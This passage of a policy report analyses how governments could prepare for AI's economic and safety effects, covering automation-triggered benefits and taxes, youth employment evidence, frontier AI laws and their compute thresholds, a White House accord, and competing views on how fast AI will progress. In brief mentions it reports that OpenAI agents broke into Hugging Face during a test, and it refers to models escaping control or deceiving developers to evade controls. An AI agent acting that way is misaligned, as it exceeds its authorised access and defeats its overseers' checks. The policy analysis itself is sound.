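The IMF also considers good outcomes, but they are modest. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade, which would leave output about 5% higher than it would otherwise be. Human-directed compounding could plausibly produce that gain, which is far from the British government's Take-Off scenario.

The IMF also hosted a workshop in December 2025 to plan for different AI scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it. Officials can discuss extreme futures at a workshop, but they need a stress test to estimate which banks would fail in them. Neither the IMF's October scenarios nor the Bank of England's 2025 test estimated this for recursive self-improvement. In its November report, the Bank of England treats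 rapid progress mainly as a source of cyberattacks and operational failures, including problems in controlling groups of AI agents.

A test of very fast progress would need different assumptions from a test of a crash. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, and much faster growth could push them higher. A ten-year bond that pays everything at maturity loses about 9% of its value when interest rates rise by one percentage point, so a bank that had moved its money from AI shares into long-term government bonds could still make a large loss. Older data centres might also lose value as chips and algorithms improved, and people who had lost their jobs to AI might stop paying their mortgages.

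## Employment and tax plans tied to the pace of automation

If people direct AI research while AI does much of the work, other offices can divide work the same way. A few people would set the tasks and check the results, and employers would need fewer staff to do the work in between. Governments could pay for retraining, replace lost wages and tax the new profits. But some of these measures take years to set up, and nobody knows how many people will need them or when. Several economists and AI companies therefore want to tie each measure to how fast automation removes jobs.

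### Measures for three speeds of disruption

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas, most of them from outside experts, by how badly and how fast AI might disrupt work. Anthropic does not endorse all of them.

| Pace of disruption | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Training grants; tax breaks for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for power plants and data centres |
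| Moderate, with measurable losses of wages and jobs | Adjustment assistance for displaced workers; taxes on AI use or computing hardware |
| Fast, with dramatic job losses | Public funds with stakes in AI; a value-added tax; a low-rate tax on business wealth |

Some measures need to begin before there is evidence of disruption, because permits take years. A new American power plant typically waits four to six years for approval to connect to the grid, and state reviews mean that a new transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. Anthropic suggests that agencies analyse the environmental effects of data centres and similar facilities in advance, so that each later project needs a shorter review. But the company needs the power itself, and more power would also speed up the automation whose effects the other measures are meant to cushion. Training grants could start sooner. The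 think tank American Compass proposes paying employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions.

Adjustment assistance would offer retraining and other support to people who lose their jobs to AI, as a US programme has done for people who lose theirs to foreign trade. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting with about $700 million a year and adjusting the programme's size as displacement changes. At an illustrative $10,000 per person, this budget would help 70,000 people a year. One percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and helping all of them would cost $17 billion. Congress could approve the money in weeks, but an agency would need longer to hire advisers, find training places and decide who qualifies.

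Taxes on AI use could help pay for this. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose studying a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce and developers charge for. If AI systems became major consumers of resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, although it would distort investment. A fixed tax per token would add proportionally more to the price as prices fell. A tax of $0.50 per million tokens adds 5% to a price of $10 but 50% to a price of $1. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this problem, but firms that run open models on their own computers would pay neither token tax because they don't buy tokens.

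A public investment fund buys stakes in AI companies or other assets and pays citizens from the returns. Paying about 260 million American adults $1,000 a year from a 5% return would require a $5.2 trillion fund. A government that invested $200 billion a year at that return would need about 17 years to build one that large. Anthropic's 2025 article proposes such funds only for fast disruption, when a 17-year delay would do the most harm.

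### From scenarios to explicit triggers

Anthropic (2026) partly corrected this in its June *Economic Policy Framework*. The company now wants the US government to set up investment accounts for citizens before disruption is visible, because the money needs time to grow. It also proposes unemployment rates at which stronger measures should begin.

| Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, training grants and wage insurance, which tops up pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs |
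| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them, and rules or incentives to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes, possibly including a universal basic income |

Anthropic designed these measures for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they suit human-directed compounding better than recursive self-improvement. It also warns that some early measures could become harmful if demand for human labour fell permanently. For example, a tax credit for keeping staff helps in a temporary shock, but could make people's income depend even more on having a job just as jobs become too scarce.

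Korinek had earlier distinguished scenarios by how AI progresses instead of by unemployment. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the IMF's magazine, set out different paths for AI and recommended preparing reforms for several of them. His slides for JVI, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), describe three scenarios and give each more than a 10% chance. In one, AI raises productivity much as the internet did. In the others, artificial general intelligence arrives within 20 years or within three to five. Korinek describes a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining workers more productive. In the scenarios with artificial general intelligence, output grows faster, but automation outpaces capital accumulation and workers lose out.

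A trigger based on AI capability could give more warning than one based on unemployment, but it could also start expensive support for job losses that never happen. A government could use both, modernising its benefit system when AI reaches a set level of capability and paying larger benefits when unemployment reaches a set rate.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds". The company's summary does not specify how disruption would be measured or what the thresholds would be. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only if AI caused severe disruption. If so, a legislature would begin setting up support, which is slow work, during a crisis. That is a good reason to enact an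 automatic rule earlier, when lawmakers can vote for it without committing to immediate spending.

### The gap among young workers

The clearest sign of disruption so far is among Americans at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks were to language models.

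Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other occupations, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

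Remote work is a competing explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers prefer experienced people. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Estimated separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

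The Stanford team tried the same correction with its own data and got a different result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 19.3% relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 18.5% after controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. However, Lambert and Schindler measured the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. The gap's growth since 2025 is harder to explain by remote work, which had spread years earlier.

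Education is a more serious problem for the Stanford result. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 5.9%, too small to distinguish from zero. Employers may have needed fewer graduates for other reasons, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

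Evidence on recent graduates also points to causes other than AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among both young graduates and young people without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, finds that graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to find exposed jobs, but that the deterioration began months before ChatGPT appeared.

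These disputes make it hard to administer support only for people who lost their jobs to AI. If economists with hundreds of millions of records cannot separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, an official is unlikely to manage it for one applicant. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a proposal by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick to expand unemployment programmes for everyone, without asking applicants to prove that AI eliminated their jobs.

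### Faster work and small national effects

In software, large gains for individual workers can shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The cumulative effect of all three generations of tools was a 180% rise in commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

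People still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified example, suppose one stage of human work follows the coding and both matter equally. If the amount of code is X times its old level and human effort stays the same, output is

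Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3).

If X is 2.8, as it was for commits, Y is 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26. This limit is stricter than the one Amdahl's law gives for equal shares, because code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other here. But the study omits most software that companies build for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

AI's effect on national productivity also depends on how much of the country's work it affects. Employ America reports that 3.7% of firms in a Census Bureau survey used AI in September 2023. Even if a much larger share used it, the national effect could be small. Suppose firms that use AI do 22% of the country's work, use it for a fifth of that work and produce 30% more per hour in that fifth. National output per hour would then rise by 0.22 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 1.3%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation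 if spread over three years.

The AI developers are also a small part of the economy. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $135 billion a year, as press reports suggest, that is less than half a per cent of US output. Their revenue per employee can be very high without raising the national average much.

Official statistics are also too slow or too coarse. The monthly US unemployment rate appears early in the following month, but the household survey behind it is too small to track 22-to-25-year-olds reliably by occupation. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages covers nearly all employers, but it takes about five months to appear and does not record workers' ages or occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP data to give an earlier view. However, ADP's customers do not perfectly represent American firms, and the gap is larger in its data than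 in national surveys.

### The case for slow adjustment

Some economists think these small effects will stay small for a long time. Daron Acemoglu, whose work Anthropic cites at the cautious end of its range, expects only modest growth from AI. National studies in Denmark and the US found no discernible link between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Money describes a study in which changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release looked much like those during earlier waves of technology.

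If Lambert and Schindler are right, ordinary unemployment insurance and better training may be enough. They see some cause for optimism in their result, because managers can learn to train junior staff who work remotely. More dramatic policies would be needed if AI were the main cause.

But much of this evidence describes earlier tools. In the software study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while the full set of tools, including autonomous agents, raised them by 30%. The slow-adjustment view is most plausible if people keep doing the review and other work that now limits output. If AI takes over that work too, past growth in releases will be a poor guide to future growth. Hiring can also fall for years before total employment does, since firms keep their experienced staff.

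### Testing an automatic rule

A law could lengthen unemployment benefits and add training places when unemployment among graduates under 29 has been at least half a percentage point above its 2017–19 average for two consecutive quarters. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reports that this rate averaged 3.7% in 2022–25, compared with 3.1% in 2017–19, so these measures would probably already have taken effect.

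That would probably have been a false alarm about AI. Emanuel and her co-authors attribute 64% of the increase up to 2024 to remote work, which leaves about 0.2 points for AI and every other cause. The extra benefits would still have helped people without work, but a tax on AI use with the same trigger would have penalised AI companies for a problem that mostly had other causes. A trigger can therefore be accurate enough for general support but too inaccurate for a tax on AI use.

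Random error can also trigger the rule, as it can with Anthropic's acceleration threshold. If the true increase is 0.3 points and the quarterly estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.2 points, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 12 estimates reaches the rule's threshold, but only a 22% chance that two in a row do.

The rule would miss people whom the statistics don't capture. Recent graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so a trigger based on claims data would leave many of them out. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that the US household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. The survey therefore can't show which occupation a first-time jobseeker failed to enter. The same study found that the fall in employment in exposed occupations was concentrated among young workers without a degree,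 whom a trigger for graduates would not cover.

A policy trigger based on the national unemployment rate could miss a hiring slowdown that affects a whole cohort of young people. Suppose 3 million young people would have jobs exposed to AI if hiring had kept pace, and the shortfall is 19%, or 570,000 jobs. Even if every missing job left one more person unemployed, the national rate would rise by only a third of a percentage point. Anthropic proposes also watching wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but has not said what levels of these should trigger action.

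Delay is the worst problem if AI displaces people quickly. Suppose a legislature adopts Anthropic's 10% unemployment threshold and requires the quarterly average to exceed it for two quarters before payments start. Unemployment starts at 5% and rises by half a point a month from January, a pace typical of a severe recession. It reaches 10% in October, and the averages for October to December and January to March both exceed the threshold. Officials see the second average in April. If the benefit offices then need three months to change their systems, payments begin in July, when unemployment is about 14%.

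Three months may be optimistic, since many US states took months to implement emergency extensions of unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The country's Extended Benefits programme already lengthens payments when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that its triggers can fire late and unevenly. Updating the computers in advance would save time however AI develops.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule based on the change in unemployment, which is triggered when the three-month average rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. In the example, February's figures would trigger it more than a year before the 10% rule. An ordinary recession would also trigger it, but longer benefits would still be useful then. The rule can miss a gradual rise. If unemployment rose by 0.03 points a month, the rule would never be triggered, although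 the rate would be 3.6 points higher after ten years.

A legislature could combine the two, so that a rise starts temporary benefits and a persistently high level starts lasting support. The payroll data could trigger preparation, such as reserving training places.

### Income and power in few hands

The other main risk of this trajectory is that a few organisations could earn much of a country's income with hardly any staff. Unemployment triggers do not cover this risk, because people might still have jobs while a larger share of income went to the owners of AI companies and computing hardware.

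This would weaken public finances because governments generally tax work more heavily than capital. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and are taxed at 25%, while the rest is capital income taxed at 15%. Tax revenue is then 21% of national income. If the wage share falls to 40%, revenue falls to 19%. The economy would have to grow by more than 10% to bring in as much as before, and more people may need support by then. Raising the tax rate on capital income to about 18% would restore the 21%, but companies could move profits or data centres to countries with lower taxes.

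Lost wages can also reduce demand. In September, Anthropic published three economic scenarios that estimate how much AI could increase output. Fortune (2026) points out that the model behind them leaves out policy responses and whether people could afford to buy what AI produces. The scenarios therefore cannot show how much redistribution an economy would need to maintain consumer spending.

Power could concentrate even if governments replaced everyone's income. Employers have to consider whether their workers will strike, resign or report abuses, but a company that runs mostly on AI has fewer workers who could do so. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* describes a possible future in which the companies that own the AI systems pay people stipends and become private welfare institutions. Voters could not remove the managers who set the payments, and people might need to remain customers to receive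 them.

A public fund would give citizens a claim on AI companies' profits that did not depend on the companies' goodwill. But if the fund mostly held AI shares, the government would lose money whenever it imposed a rule that lowered their price. The fund would also shrink if AI plateaued and investors sold those shares. Spreading its investments across the whole economy would reduce both problems, although citizens would gain less if AI companies captured most of the growth.

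## Frontier AI laws and how they provide for change

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that covers developers of the most capable AI models. Legislators had to decide which models to cover without knowing how fast AI would improve, so they set thresholds for the number of operations used in training, which developers can measure. These thresholds go out of date as developers find better algorithms. How well the laws keep up depends largely on who may change the thresholds and how long a change takes.

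### Which models and developers the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two criteria. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a systemic risk, and it has no revenue test.

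| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Models used only inside the company | Who may change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours | As in California | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 |
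| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours | As in California | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful, because the rules generally start when a model enters the market | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce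 its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer will review the developer's unredacted documents every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

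### How a compute line ages

Suppose that algorithms need three times less compute each year for the same result. After t years, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 3^t. This falls to 10^25 when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A developer could then train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute and stay far below the threshold in all three states. Soon afterwards, a model of the same capability would also fall below the EU's threshold.

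Estimates of the rate differ, partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli's factor of 2.5 a year is for the cost of running models, while the OECD's halving time of eight months is for training. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of about 3 and cite one estimate of 10.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
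| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 2.2 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

If AI sped up algorithmic research so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, a model trained at a law's compute threshold could be matched with a tenth of the compute about 13 months later. The threshold could keep going out of date even if AI reached a plateau, since researchers might keep reducing the compute needed to train models long after the best ones stopped improving.

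A fixed compute threshold also becomes too low as training runs grow. Compute for the leading runs has more than quadrupled each year. At that rate, two years after a developer trains a leading model with 10^26 operations, its successors would use at least 1.6 × 10^27. A threshold still set at 10^26 would then cover models well behind the frontier and miss models that match the original's capabilities with less compute.

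Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, which points to a higher threshold. But if a 2026 model could help someone make a biological weapon, a cheaper equivalent in 2028 would be just as dangerous, and covering it would require a lower threshold. California's legislators recognised this problem, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

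The revenue test can also take effect late. A company growing tenfold a year might earn $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028, yet it would not count as a large developer until January 2029. Until then it would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it would not need a risk framework.

### Who can move the line

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations for updating the law by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature then has to pass another law to make any changes. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took almost a year to come into effect. If a revision took as long, and algorithms became three times as efficient in that time, the new threshold would be off by a factor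 of three when it took effect.

Legislators could write an automatic adjustment into the law, such as dividing the threshold by three every year, but they would have to guess the rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would fall 27-fold in three years when an 8-fold cut was enough, and the law would cover many models that posed little danger. A yearly schedule that officials could correct would limit such errors.

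New York's RAISE Act gives officials more power. Large developers will pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The act does not expressly let the office change the definitions, so changing the compute threshold probably still requires a legislative vote. Illinois officials can recommend changes, but SB 315 does not let them revise the definitions.

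The EU's method may be the fastest. The AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. These powers are useful when AI's trajectory is unknown, but they depend on the Commission having current information and being willing to use it.

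### Fixed dates and the EU's postponement

The EU took a different approach and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models stayed in force.

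The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. If AI improves slowly, companies avoid building compliance systems twice and the final rules still fit the technology. But even if AI plateaus, people who apply for jobs or loans lose 16 months of protection from systems already in use.

If AI improves quickly, the rules may also fit badly when they take effect. Time horizons that double every four months grow 16-fold in 16 months. An employer that used AI to rank applications in 2026 might by then let agents run the whole recruitment process, perhaps without anyone having planned how to supervise them.

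In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that most high-risk duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. This readiness trigger could have started the duties early, but companies find a fixed date easier to plan for. A legislature could combine the two by setting a latest date and listing events, such as a serious incident, that would bring simpler duties forward.

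A law's start date can matter more than how quickly the legislature passes it. Illinois senators filed the first amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed the act eight weeks later. But the act does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until January 2028. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow more than 20-fold between the signing and that date.

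### Early mistakes and cheap information

Opponents of early regulation fear that states will lock in rules that turn out to be wrong. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His warning applies less to the three frontier laws, which share their main definitions and exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties. The laws set different reporting deadlines, but a developer can meet all of them by using the shortest.

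Recent history also gives little sign that early rules are hard to undo. Before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Both states weakened their rules, so legislators should not assume that later revisions will tighten a law.

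The case for information duties is that they add little work for developers and help however AI capability develops. The leading developers already publish frameworks, and the states accept a model's ordinary system card as its transparency report. If capability plateaus, incident reports still show how people misuse existing models. If it accelerates, officials need those reports sooner. But none of the three states gives officials an express power to halt a model because of what they read, so the information can only help some later measure come sooner.

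Even a reporting requirement can have a mistake built into it. All three state laws define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or large-scale harm. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That incident may not have met the definition unless the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. A broader definition would have produced more reports, some of them trivial, but also a record of near misses.

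Like Mengesha's registry, the duty to follow a published framework gives a company a reason to keep its promises vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are small: $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year, so bad publicity probably deters companies more than the penalty does.

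### The White House accord and action in Congress

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

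CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the year, have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have its board committee meet by that date. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But a company can leave the accord without penalty, and the auditors report to its board, not to a regulator. The accord needs no compute threshold because it applies to named companies, so it won't cover a new developer unless that developer signs.

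The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its first report is due within 120 days, or by early February if the count began with the announcement on 4 October. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such an investigation may uncover past conduct, but it does not regularly provide data on AI research.

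The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law.

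That change would leave states free to correct a federal mistake. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on such state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold over three years. But someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and companies could spend years in court over it.

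The revised bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation.

### What a regulator would see before a release

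Most reports under these laws would not reveal that AI R&D had accelerated. Developers publish transparency reports only when they release a model. Incident reports require an incident, and a company can double its pace of research without one. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be well before release. But compute is a poor signal of better algorithms, because a company that finds them faster can build a stronger model with the same number of operations.

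The state laws come closest by requiring summaries of risks from internal use. California's requirement was in force in the months before Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met. On the normal schedule, the state's Office of Emergency Services should have received three summaries from each large developer by the end of September. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any mentioned faster research. Developers also have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk, and faster research does not by itself count as a catastrophic risk under the law. California lets developers choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to one.

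Employees could warn of a danger sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and Illinois protect certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger, but New York's act does not. Even with protection, an engineer who saw the pace of AI progress double might hesitate to report it, because the danger would be neither specific nor certain.

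New York could use its power to add reporting requirements to fill part of the gap after the act takes effect in January 2027. The office could ask each large developer for the same few figures every quarter, such as the pace of improvement against a fixed baseline, the compute that research agents use and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic, which kept figures like these out of METR's public report, could give them to the office in confidence. Nobody has yet tested whether the act allows such detailed demands.

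Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Trahan has not released the full text, and when the duties apply will depend largely on how it defines that term. If they began only once human involvement was small, they would not have covered Anthropic in October 2026, when people still directed its research.

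## Resilience first, or preparation for an intelligence explosion

Two papers from 2025 give governments very different advice about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI will spread slowly and that society should get better at withstanding harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about ten years. They want governments to make some decisions before that begins, because better AI would arrive too late to help with them.

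### Slow diffusion and many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in five steps:

1. A new AI method changes the world only after companies have built products with it and people have learned to use them.
2. Those stages are slow, above all where mistakes are costly, so the largest effects will take decades.
3. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which a model often can't see, so safeguards inside the model cannot be the main defence.
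4. Experts will go on disagreeing about catastrophic risks, and nobody has a sound basis for giving them probabilities. Governments should therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong.
5. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations fails this test, because it is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on the same few models and safeguards.

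They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

History supports the first two steps. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Generative AI seemed to spread faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. But that figure is for the chatbots of 2024, before agents could do hours of work alone.

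Phishing illustrates the third step. A model cannot distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. But email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, but objects that it acquires dangerous abilities even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, not on slow adoption.

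Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defense. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. The comparison is less reassuring outside software, because a software update cannot protect people from a new biological virus. To defend against biological attacks, the two researchers rely on controlling materials and equipment and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

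Harm that begins inside a developer is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so they care little about how fast researchers improve it. They also expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A failed test is the kind of early warning Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but this one reached another company's systems.

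The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because a more dangerous technology makes it even more important not to slow down defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean predictable. They favour resilience partly because institutions will have to react to effects that nobody foresaw.

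### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the compute used to train leading AI models grows about 4.5-fold. They estimate that better training algorithms and improvements made after training each add a further factor of 3, so the combined effective input to the best models grows about 40-fold a year. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

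According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a century's progress in a decade would be likely even without recursive self-improvement and even if training compute stopped growing. The paper's proposed preparations would therefore also be useful if humans still directed AI's compounding progress, or if AI plateaued after it could replace researchers. If it plateaued earlier, much of the preparation would be unnecessary.

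Their next premise is that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. During the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would make ten months of progress at today's pace during a month's delay.

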